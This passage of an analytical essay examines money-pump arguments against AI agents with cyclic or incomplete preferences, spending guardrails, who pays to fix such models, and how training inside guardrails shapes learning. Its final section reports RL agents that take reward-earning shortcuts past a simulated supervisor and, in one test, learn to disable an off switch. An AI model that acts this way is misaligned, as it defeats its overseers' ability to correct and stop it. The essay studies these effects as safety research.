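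One reader was not persuaded. However the chances turn out, the committee never ranks the result of taking anchovy below mushroom, and sometimes it ranks it higher. Keeping mushroom therefore still looks like a dominated choice. Thornley showed that the principle behind this objection creates cycles of its own. Take an agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or subtracted from either, and offer it two coin flips:

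| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | Album minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| Flip 2 | Egg minus $1 | Album plus $1 |

Under the principle, one option beats another if it is better on one side of the coin and not worse on the other, even if the two are unranked there. The album then beats flip 1, flip 1 beats the egg, the egg beats flip 2, and flip 2 beats the album. This is a cycle, so an agent that wants to avoid cycles has good reason to reject the principle.

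Thornley conceded that a far-sighted designer might gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. A principal who writes rules for a composite that judges one trade at a time is in the same position as that designer, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for such a composite than for an agent that plans ahead.

Even so, the designer gains only if she can predict which offers are likely. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it ends up with an item it could have had in improved form is

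0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

No value of p changes this, so a fixed preference between A and B would not help.

### Remembering what the agent turned down

An agent that compares whole plans should also never settle for something worse than an option it has already turned down. A guardrail could enforce this by keeping a list of everything the agent has given up or declined. It would block any trade that leads to something the model ranks below an item on the list or below what the agent now holds. The agent would always be allowed to keep what it has.

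If the model's preferences are merely incomplete, this works well. Gustafsson designed a money pump for such agents, the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the model holds A and cannot rank A against B, even when a few dollars separate them. It knows that these offers await it:

1. Pay $1 and keep A, and the offers stop.
2. If it declines, it may pay $2 and keep A, and the offers stop.
3. If it declines again, it may swap A for B at no charge, and the offers stop.
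4. If it declines a third time, it may swap A for B for $1.

At the last offer, the model might keep A or pay $1 for B. Declining a free B therefore risks paying for B later and can't lead to anything the model likes better, so a cautious model would take the free B. One step earlier, it would choose between A for $2 and a free B, and it might pick either. Declining the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for A, so the cautious model pays $1 for headphones that it could have kept for nothing.

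The memory rule removes both risks. After the agent has declined a free B, the guardrail will not let it pay for B. After it has declined to pay $1 for A, the guardrail will not let it pay $2. The agent no longer needs to guard against its later choices, so it can decline every offer and keep A. The guardrail would block the $1 payment in any case, because A minus a dollar is worse than A.

With the A, B, C cycle, the memory rule prevents the loss only by overriding the model's preferences. Suppose each exchange costs $1. If the shop offers B first, the composite pays $1 for B and stops there, because the guardrail blocks the swap for C. If the shop offers C first, the model declines it. The guardrail then blocks B, because the model prefers C to B, so the composite keeps A and spends nothing.

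In either order, the model never ends up with something it ranks below its starting position, so the shop cannot complete a cycle of trades. But the shop can influence which pair the principal ends up with by choosing the order of its offers.

If the shop offers all three pairs at once, the memory rule gives no guidance because the agent has not turned anything down. The usual advice, to choose an option that is not worse than any other, rules out all three. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better than the excluded option and everything the excluded option beats. This rule allows all three pairs but excludes paying $1 extra for A. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes a different rule, Strong Maximality, and proves that it always leaves something to choose if and only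 if the preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, a condition that the headphone preferences fail.

Suppose the model picks C anyway, perhaps because the shop listed it first. It has now turned down A and B. It prefers A to C, but the guardrail blocks the swap because the model prefers B to A. The same thing happens whichever pair it picks, so the memory rule makes an arbitrary first choice permanent.

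### Petersen's result and larger worlds

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's informal policy into a formal rule and proved that it works for a wide class of agents. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences require it to take a sure loss, while in a non-forcing pump they only allow the loss, as when an agent swaps an egg for an album and then swaps the album and a dollar for the egg. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if neither kind of pump works on it.

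His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on Bradley's. The agent first removes any plan that is worse than another, given its present options. It then removes any remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. This second step only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences.

Petersen requires that no cycle in the agent's preferences include a strict preference, which is close to what the approver proof assumed about the approver. The preferences need not be complete, or even transitive. An agent that follows the rule and knows what its choices will lead to never ends up with something worse than it could have had, even if it reconsiders its plan at every step. The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices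 doesn't need that condition.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen's result as a reason to doubt that rational agents must maximize expected utility. It adds that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill any gaps in them without contradiction. The A, B, C cycle has no gaps, and Petersen's theorem does not cover it.

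The remaining dispute is whether such an agent would come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth suspected that small examples hide this because they assume many trades never come up. He expected the missing preferences to matter more in a larger world with more trades on offer.

Petersen replied that his theorems hold for decision problems of any size. He also examined agents that discover options they had not foreseen. If the options stay the same, the agent's choice among the best of them remains arbitrary, however many decisions it faces. If new options appear, some of these choices can stop being arbitrary, but not all. For example, an agent might be able to rank headphones, speakers and keyboards within each category but not across categories. However many new products it meets, there will always be at least three options among which its choice is arbitrary.

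Wentworth objected that Petersen had removed the problem by definition, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference. If an agent can have A, A plus a dollar, or B, it may choose B today and A plus a dollar tomorrow.

Within one task, the agent's purchases may well look like those of a utility maximizer, as Wentworth says, but over many tasks, gaps in its preferences would show up as choices that vary for no apparent reason. For a composite, this depends partly on how long the guardrail keeps its list of rejected offers. If it clears the list after each purchase, the agent can choose differently next time. If it never clears the list, an agent that once turned down A plus a dollar can never again swap something else for plain A, and more of its options are ruled out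 as the list grows.

Complete preferences also take more computation in a larger world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. Agents with these utility functions have to approximate, so the gains from completing their preferences would have to be weighed against the computation required.

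### Keeping to a plan

The memory rule resembles resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan even when it would otherwise choose differently. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences could avoid exploitation in the Upfront Money Pump by planning to decline every offer. The memory rule requires only a record of earlier offers, not a plan, but both approaches make choices depend on options that are no longer available.

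Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent follows its plan even when it would rather not. He considers this irrational, because once the agent prefers to deviate, the plan no longer serves its ends. In another, the agent changes its preferences to match the plan. He argues that if agents must abandon their preferences to escape exploitation, this confirms that something was wrong with those preferences.

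In two further versions, the agent cares about sticking to its plans. Gustafsson replies that any such concern belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that caring about a past plan for its own sake is irrational. By then, the missed chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. *Choices without preferences*, a psychological analysis, is more sympathetic to this kind of behavior.

The paper uses a rational account of incomplete preferences to explain the sunk cost effect and people's attachment to the status quo, which researchers usually treat as errors.

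In the version closest to the memory rule, the agent follows its plan unless it actively prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that this rule doesn't require an agent to act against its preferences, and that it would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees no reason why rationality would require that. At the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get B for free, so paying $1 for it is not irrational.

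In the remaining version, the agent cannot deviate from a plan once it has adopted it, which is almost literally a description of a guardrail. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of planning, because people who make plans can still break them. He adds that removing later options changes the decision problem, and that an exploiter could set the price of removing them too high. A guardrail does change the problem, but the principal sets it up before the shop makes any offers, so the shop cannot charge her for it.

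As in his exchange with Thornley, these objections concern what rationality requires. They don't show that the guardrail will fail, because a payment system can follow an instruction to block a trade without having a reason to block it.

### What an enforcer would need to know

To enforce the full memory rule, a guardrail needs a record of past offers and knowledge of the model's preferences. Both are harder to get than a price or a seller's name. A payment log lists purchases, but the rule also depends on offers the agent declined. The record also has to cover every card and account, because if the agent gives up A using one card and buys it back at a loss using another, neither card's log contains both trades.

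The guardrail could ask the model for its preferences or infer them from its earlier proposals, but the answers may change with the wording of the question or the next version of the model. A simpler rule avoids this problem by forbidding the agent from ending up with an item at a higher total cost than it could have had it for earlier. The rule only compares costs for the same item, so the guardrail needs only a record of past offers and prices.

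| Guardrail | What it needs to know | Result of the cycle, starting from A and offering B first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements by the principal's ranking | Her ranking, what she holds and the fee | Depends on her ranking, but never a loss by it |
| Never pay more for an item than it would have cost before | Past offers and prices | C, with $2 spent |
| Never take anything the model ranks below an earlier option | Past offers and the model's preferences | B, with $1 spent |

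The simpler rule stops the circle of swaps only at the last one, so it leaves the model with a pair it ranks below the one it started with. The principal's own ranking is a better standard than the model's wherever she can supply it. If she can rank only some of the options, she could combine her partial ranking with a record of past offers. The agent could then make swaps that she has no view about, but it could never leave her with something she ranks below what she had. She might still pay fees for swaps that bring her no clear benefit, and an approver who insisted on improvements would have refused those swaps.

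Any rule that remembers declined offers can also block sensible purchases. Suppose the agent passes up a pair of headphones at $80 on Monday to look for something cheaper, finds nothing, and returns on Tuesday, when the price is $85. The principal is still willing to pay $85, but the guardrail blocks the purchase because the agent could have had the same pair for less. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs matters in practice here, because Monday's price is no longer available and refusing Tuesday's leaves the principal without headphones.

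## Whether the pressure falls on the rules or on the model

Every guardrail lets some losses through, blocks some good purchases or takes work to write. Whoever has to deal with these problems has a reason to change the rules or the model.

### Four conditions

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways coherence pressure would work. An agent may reform its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce agents may make them more consistent, or consistent agents may outcompete the others.

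On her account, the pressure depends on what the agent wants, not on whether an observer can make sense of its behavior. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

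Having a reason to change doesn't mean that change will follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, says that something like four conditions must hold before an inconsistency changes the entity that has it:

1. The entity can detect the inconsistency.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the entity to make the problem a priority.
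3. The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
4. It can alter its own preferences.

Grace adds that similar conditions might apply to an outsider with power over the agent, such as its creators. A shopping agent usually has two such outsiders: the *deployer*, who puts the model to work and writes its guardrails, and the *developer*, who trains it. In the headphone example, the principal is also the deployer, but she did not train the model.

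### Who meets the conditions

A cycle is hard for all three to detect because it shows up only across several trades. The model can notice that it has returned to A if it has a record of owning A before. If it starts each task with no record, it sees only a single reasonable swap. The deployer can see from her bank statement that $100 is gone and that the same headphones are on her desk, but she can't tell from this which preferences caused the loss.

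The developer has the most data but may be unable to link the actions of a single agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are a model's individual requests to use a piece of software. The researchers could not reliably link the calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface into complete sessions. In data like these, one agent's swaps from A to B, B to C and C to A could look like sensible trades by three different agents.

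How much the loss matters depends on whose money it is. The model has no money of its own, so the loss matters to it only if it cares about the principal's money. If the deployer is paying, she will probably notice a loss of $100 a month but might not notice $2. The developer loses nothing unless customers leave, demand refunds or pay less for the model.

It is unclear what would motivate an agent with cyclic preferences to change them. The agent lost $3 through three trades, each of which it considered worth more than the $1 it paid. As AI Impacts points out, such an agent could infer that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of good trades. If the deployer has a stable ranking of the headphones, she can see which trades were bad by her own standards.

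The model's position looks weakest on the ability to change. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model gave out many discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of its customers, the model agreed that this was an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The episode shows that a model can recognize a costly habit, announce a change and still fail to make it. It was not a preference cycle, however, and newer models with better memory might keep to such a decision.

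A deployer can rewrite her rules or switch to another model, but she usually cannot alter the model she has. Only the developer can readily do that, and even a deliberate repair may fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to match pears. It is now indifferent between oranges and pears, but its preferences still form a cycle because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs but doesn't know.

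### What an outsider wants from the agent

Grace qualifies the remark about outsiders. An outsider with power over an agent may want the agent's preferences to match the outsider's own, but it is less clear that the outsider has any further reason to want them to be coherent. Matching the outsider's preferences would make the agent more coherent only to the extent that the outsider's preferences are more coherent than the agent's.

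With the ban on swapping C for A, for example, the cyclic model gained $8 for a principal who valued C at $10 more than A. A consistent model that ranked A first would have kept A and gained her nothing. She has no reason to pay to make the model consistent if it would then choose the headphones she values less.

The same motive can also lead an owner to change a model that is already consistent. Grace describes a creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. The creature is still coherent, because a red ball on Tuesday can be a different good. But suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You and the AI together could have done better, so you have a reason to change the AI.

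Grace expects that reform for the sake of coherence will usually leave an entity close to where it started, with fewer internal conflicts. A model that reformed itself would therefore end up with preferences similar to its original ones but more consistent. If a deployer or developer reforms it instead, the result should move toward what that person wants, and any inconsistency that doesn't harm their interests may remain.

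### A $200 rule or a new model

Suppose the principal's cap limits her net loss to $100 a month, and the shop takes the full amount every month, so she loses $1,200 a year. She can pay someone $200 to write and test a rule that stops the cycle, such as a no-loss rule that uses her own values for the headphones. She recovers the $200 in two months and is $1,000 better off after a year.

If removing the cycle from the model itself cost $2 million, she would need more than 1,600 years to recover the money at $1,200 a year, so changing the model would make no financial sense for her.

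The comparison changes if 100,000 deployers have the same model and the same problem. Together they lose $10 million a month, so a $2 million repair to the model would recover its cost in about six days. But the deployers could also stop the loss by changing their rules, so the repair should be compared with the cost of those changes rather than with the loss. At $200 per deployer, changing the rules would cost $20 million, still ten times the cost of repairing the model.

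| Deployments | Yearly loss under the cap alone | Cost of changing every rule | Cost of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $200 | $2 million |
| 10,000 | $12 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 100,000 | $120 million | $20 million | $2 million |

With these invented prices, the model is the cheaper thing to change once there are more than 10,000 deployments. In general, the developer's repair is cheaper when

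F < N × r,

where F is the cost of the repair, N is the number of deployments and r is the cost of changing the rules in one of them. This assumes that the repair works everywhere and breaks nothing else.

Scale can also favor changing the rules, because a card company could make one change for all its customers. The company doesn't know each principal's values, so it couldn't easily supply a no-loss rule, but it could offer the rule against paying more for an item than it would have cost earlier. If that rule cost $1 million to build, it would be cheaper than the developer's repair, and the model would stay as it was.

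The outcome also depends on who bears the loss, which may not be the party that can fix the problem most cheaply. The principal pays $200 for the rule because the $1,200 loss is hers. If a company ran the shopping agent for her and wrote its rules, it might leave the cap unchanged while she paid for the cycle. A repair makes financial sense for the developer only if it bears some of the loss. With 100,000 deployments, the developer would recover $2 million within a year only if more than 1.7% of the $120 million loss reached it through refunds, lost customers or lower prices.

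The order in which people act also matters. Once all the deployers have paid for their rules, no loss remains to push the developer to change the model. The developer could still attract new customers by sparing them the $200, but that is a much weaker incentive than $1,200 a year from each deployer.

Who bears such losses was still under debate in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a discussion at a banking conference about how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Money pumps add another difficulty because the agent may lose money without ever exceeding its instructions. If the principal allowed exchanges and their fees, she authorized every $1 payment. A law that made developers pay only for unauthorized purchases would leave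 her with the whole loss.

### What deployers change

The evidence suggests that deployers mostly work on what surrounds the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. About 70% gave instructions to ready-made models without adjusting their weights, the numbers set during training. 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The teams deliberately accepted less capable agents to keep more control over them.

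One reason was that models change often, and practitioners told Pan and colleagues that instructions survived upgrades better than customized weights did. Upgrades could still break a system whose instructions and tests suited the old model, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. A deployer in this position has good reason to focus on what she controls.

The figures come from 2025, when agents were less capable, and the survey probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks. The figures also concern reliability in general, and the researchers did not ask these teams about preference cycles.

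Anthropic's own shop is a more revealing case, because Anthropic both developed and deployed the model and could have trained one for the job. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in the second phase, instead of doing so, the company gave the shopkeeper better instructions and new tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which had to approve financial decisions. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

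Anthropic considered procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it denied. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, shared many of its blind spots, and often judged no better. An approver protects the principal only if its judgments are better than those of the model it oversees.

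The experiment cannot show how much the procedures achieved alone, because Anthropic also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The newer models were not specially trained in shopkeeping but were more capable in general, so the shop benefited from model improvements that its losses had not prompted. A deployer that waits for the next version may get some of the same benefit without any effort of its own.

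The procedures also fall somewhere between model and guardrail. An instruction to check prices changes what the model proposes, but the model can ignore it, which it could not do with a guardrail. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, cites a finding by McMillan that agents follow such instructions less closely as a session goes on. A deployer who instructs her model never to buy back an item it has sold may therefore see the cycle return late in a long session.

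Developers nonetheless do much of the fixing in written instructions. The same paper describes a study of 7,310 rules for AI coding tools and a survey of 99 practitioners, who said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. *Agent READMEs* (2025), which examined 2,303 instruction files, also found that developers actively maintain them. But according to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Sun and colleagues found that most instruction files for the coding tool Cursor stayed unchanged after their introduction.

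When people do revise these files, the instructions tend to pile up. *Rule Taxonomy* cites Chakrabarti, who found this in instruction files for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and called it "catastrophic remembering". Instructions were easier to remove later when the reason for each had been recorded. For a shopping agent, accumulated prohibitions could block good purchases, and a new rule could itself create a cycle, as the $10 price rule did.

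### Stopping fraud and saving time

People made these changes because an agent kept getting things wrong. Many other changes to agents' permissions have nothing to do with inconsistency, so a tighter rule is not necessarily a sign of coherence pressure.

In the autumn of 2026, banks were mainly concerned with agents' authority. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them. Cross reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab were also stopping unauthorized agents from moving customers' money. Finance departments had similar worries. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about an agent that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment, steps that companies normally divide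 among several people.

Such controls could stop a money pump by accident, because the shop cannot charge the principal's card for exchanges if her agent cannot use it. But the bank would also block an agent with consistent preferences, and it would let an agent with cyclic preferences pay if the card were properly authorized.

Other changes loosen the rules, because people get tired of approving actions. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before each one. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

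That interpretation is plausible, though people who had used the tool 750 times within months of signing up may have been unlike the other users from the start. The higher rate of interruptions also doesn't show that the users caught the right problems. As the study acknowledges, software is unusually easy to check because a user can test the code before releasing it, whereas a principal who lets 30 small payments through may not be able to recover the money.

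By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking users for approval wasn't working well. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without review, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic therefore changed the default for most individual and team plans to a classifier that automatically checks each action.

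To compare human testers with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects.

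If the principal refused the headphone shop's $1 exchanges at these rates, and her first refusal ended the series, she would lose an average of about $5 at the early rate and $19 at the later one. Her real refusal rate might well be lower, because an exchange fee looks much less alarming than a command to delete files. Removing the approval rule would then take away little protection.

Replacing her with a classifier doesn't necessarily restore that protection. Anthropic's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It could get much better at blocking file deletions and data leaks without getting any better at detecting that an agent has bought the same headphones twice. To detect that, it would need to compare each trade with earlier ones.

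| Change | Problem it addresses | Effect on the rules | Effect on a money pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price checks in Anthropic's shop | Sales at a loss | Tighter | Helps if each trade loses money by itself |
| JPMorgan's block on agents | Unauthorized use of cards | Tighter | Stops payments on those cards |
| Broad permissions in Claude Code | Repeated requests for approval | Looser | Removes a person who might notice |
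| Claude Code's classifier | Delay and careless approval | Looser for routine actions, tighter for dangerous ones | Helps only if it takes earlier trades into account |

Of these, only the price checks address the kind of loss that coherence arguments describe, and even they cover only single bad sales, not cycles. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents. They found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions by a language model. Users who face that choice can easily end up keeping or dropping rules for convenience, whether or not the rules were preventing losses.

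### Models that need fewer guardrails

The argument that the pressure falls on the model starts with the time that approvals take. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. According to Anthropic, teams that adopted the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Some of that difference may reflect which teams adopted it, but if guardrails slow agents down by even half that much, a model that can work safely without them is worth paying for.

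Suppose a stricter rule would stop the principal's $100 monthly loss but also block purchases worth $150 a month to her. She does better to keep the cap and accept the loss, so a consistent model would be worth up to $100 a month more to her than her current one. If 100,000 principals are in this position, developers can compete for up to $10 million a month. But if a rule that costs $200 would stop the loss without blocking anything useful, a consistent model is worth only the $200 it saves her. The pressure on the model is therefore limited to the cost of the cheapest way to handle its faults, whether that is adding a rule or accepting the loss.

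There is some evidence of this kind of competition. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and published with its announcement about the classifier, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models at the time and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that advertises such a result is telling customers that its model depends less on guardrails. Developers may also loosen supervision as models improve. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

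But a model could resist malicious instructions and finish difficult tasks and still have incoherent preferences that lead it to trade headphones in a circle. Most customers would not find out before buying. Pan and colleagues found that teams chose models by trying the best ones available on their own tasks. Such a trial would reveal a cycle only if the task included a series of exchanges and someone compared the final position with the first.

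Customers may not want a full utility maximizer. Grace argues that economic incentives both favor and discourage building one. A system that pursues an objective on its own saves its user the work of planning, but if the objective is slightly wrong, pursuing it too consistently can do more harm than a system that just carries out its role. She observes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also describes a system built from a huge number of fixed responses that could tidy a house reliably without any tendency to make itself more coherent.

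The competitive argument is strongest where guardrails are burdensome and the losses come from inconsistency itself. An agent that makes thousands of small trades a day would meet both conditions, because no person could review them all and a cycle could cost a great deal before anyone noticed. A single-purchase limit would hardly burden an agent that buys one pair of headphones a year, and its developer would gain almost nothing by making its preferences consistent.

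## What training inside guardrails does to the model

A developer with no financial reason to make a model consistent may still change its preferences by accident, because the guardrails in place during training affect what the model learns. The effect depends on when the developer adds them.

A guardrail that a principal adds after training gives the model no learning signal. A $90 cap doesn't change the model's weights, however many payments it blocks. The model can still react within a session if it can read the refusals. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail placed between five Qwen language models and their tools. When refusals identified the broken rule, the models repeated blocked requests less often than when refusals gave no reason, and four of the five completed more tasks. But a model loses this adjustment if it starts its next session with no record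 of the refusals.

A guardrail present during training becomes part of the environment the model learns from, so rewards depend on what happens after the guardrail has acted. One advantage, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out, is that the model gathers experience more efficiently because it spends no time on actions already known to be unsafe. What the model learns about the guardrail depends on the learning method.

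### Four learning objectives

Langlois and Everitt introduced the distinction between proposed and executed policies to study what training inside guardrails does to a model. They call their framework the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. Researchers can state the goal of learning in several ways, which all lead to the same best policy when a model's proposed actions always take effect but can lead to different policies when executed actions can differ from proposed ones.

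Suppose the principal values A at $80, B at $84 and C at $90, and the developer rewards the model with the change in value minus fees. The model holds B. The shop won't exchange B for C directly, but for $1 each it will exchange B for A and then A for C. The first swap loses $5 and the second gains $9, for a net gain of $4. The model can make the first swap without approval, but the second needs it. The approver answers only one request in ten, silence counts as refusal, and a refusal ends the trading. Starting the exchange therefore loses $4.10 on average (−5 + 0.1 × 9), so the model would do better to keep B.

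Under the first objective, *reward maximization*, the learner looks for the policy with the highest total reward and treats everything between policy and reward as a black box. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations on a policy and favoring those that score well. The scores come from executed actions, so the learned policy fully accounts for the guardrail and, in this case, keeps B.

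The other three objectives use action values. The value of an action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × average value of the next state.

The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the headphone example leaves it out. The model proposes whichever action has the highest value. The objectives differ in how they value the next state.

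*Bellman optimality*, the basis of the Q-learning algorithm, uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the guardrail would block that action. Swapping A for C is worth $9, so swapping B for A appears to be worth $4, and the model proposes it. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy meets the Bellman optimality objective if and only if it is optimal in a world with no guardrail.

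*Virtual policy value* averages over the actions that the model itself would propose in the next state. The model would propose swapping A for C, so the first swap again appears worth $4. This objective also leads to the policy that would be best without the guardrail.

*Empirical policy value* averages over the actions that would be executed in the next state. The second swap goes through only one time in ten, so the first swap is worth −$4.10, and the model keeps B. But the formula assumes that the current action will certainly take effect, so the learned policy accounts for guardrails at later steps but not at the current one. Sometimes no policy meets this objective, because adopting the policy that is best under the values changes how the guardrail responds, which changes the values.

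### What the algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small simulated environment. An agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in simulation, but 10% of the time it gets the setting it didn't choose. Completing the task earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation. In both settings, an unintended shortcut earns 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy takes the shortcut there, the supervisor cancels the real task and the agent gets −3.

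The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Algorithm | Objective | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximization | Reality | Completes task | Shortcut | 2.7 |
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | Reality | Shortcut | Shortcut | −2.6 |
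| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | Reality | Shortcut | Shortcut | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Simulation | Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.6 |

A policy that chose reality and completed the task would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did far worse because they settled on a plan that the supervisor cancelled whenever they reached the real task. Empirical Sarsa avoided most cancellations by staying in simulation, but it never learned that completing the task there would have let it do the higher-reward real one.

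In another test, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal. On the way it could drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replaced 90% of its own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided it. In a third test, the two that had avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch. Algorithms that take modifications of their actions into account may learn to avoid guardrails in this way, so developers may sometimes prefer an algorithm that ignores guardrails.

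These four objectives do not cover every learning method. Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it leads to a better-than-average result. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in a test where the modification favored whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy and −0.46 for the other three. They left explaining this result to future work. The framework therefore shows what can happen when a model trains inside guardrails, but it doesn't predict what a particular language model will learn.

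### A blocked trade in training

Now suppose that a model already has the A, B, C cycle when a developer starts training it on headphone exchanges. The principal's values are the same as before, and each swap costs $1. The swap from A to B earns a reward of 3, the one from B to C earns 5, and the one from C to A earns −11. A guardrail blocks the swap from C to A. The immediate reward for a model that holds C is then:

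| Proposal | No guardrail | Swap blocked | Swap blocked, with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap C for A | −11 | 0 | −1 |

Without the guardrail, the model loses 11 each time it makes the last swap. Even if it then trades back to C, its net loss is 3. Training therefore pushes it to keep C, which removes the cycle. With the guardrail, both proposals leave the principal with C and earn nothing. Training therefore doesn't discourage the model from proposing the swap, and the cycle can persist however long training continues.

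The result that Q-learning finds the best policy for a world without the guardrail, which here is to keep C, doesn't apply when the guardrail blocks every swap. Langlois and Everitt's proof requires the learner to keep executing every action in every state, and a perfect block prevents that. Their version of Q-learning updates the value of the executed action, here keeping C, so the value of the swap stays wherever it started. If the guardrail let one swap in a hundred through, Q-learning would eventually learn what the swap costs and stop proposing it. For this algorithm, a guardrail that occasionally fails therefore does more to remove the cycle than a perfect one. A reward maximizer would have a much weaker incentive to change, since a proposal that succeeds once in a hundred times loses only about 11 cents on average.

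Developers can also choose which action to credit with the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the system that estimates values should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that some algorithms must record the proposal, because they can learn only from actions their own current policy produced. In the headphone case, recording the proposal gives the swap a value of 0, the same as keeping C. Neither method penalizes the model for proposing the swap.

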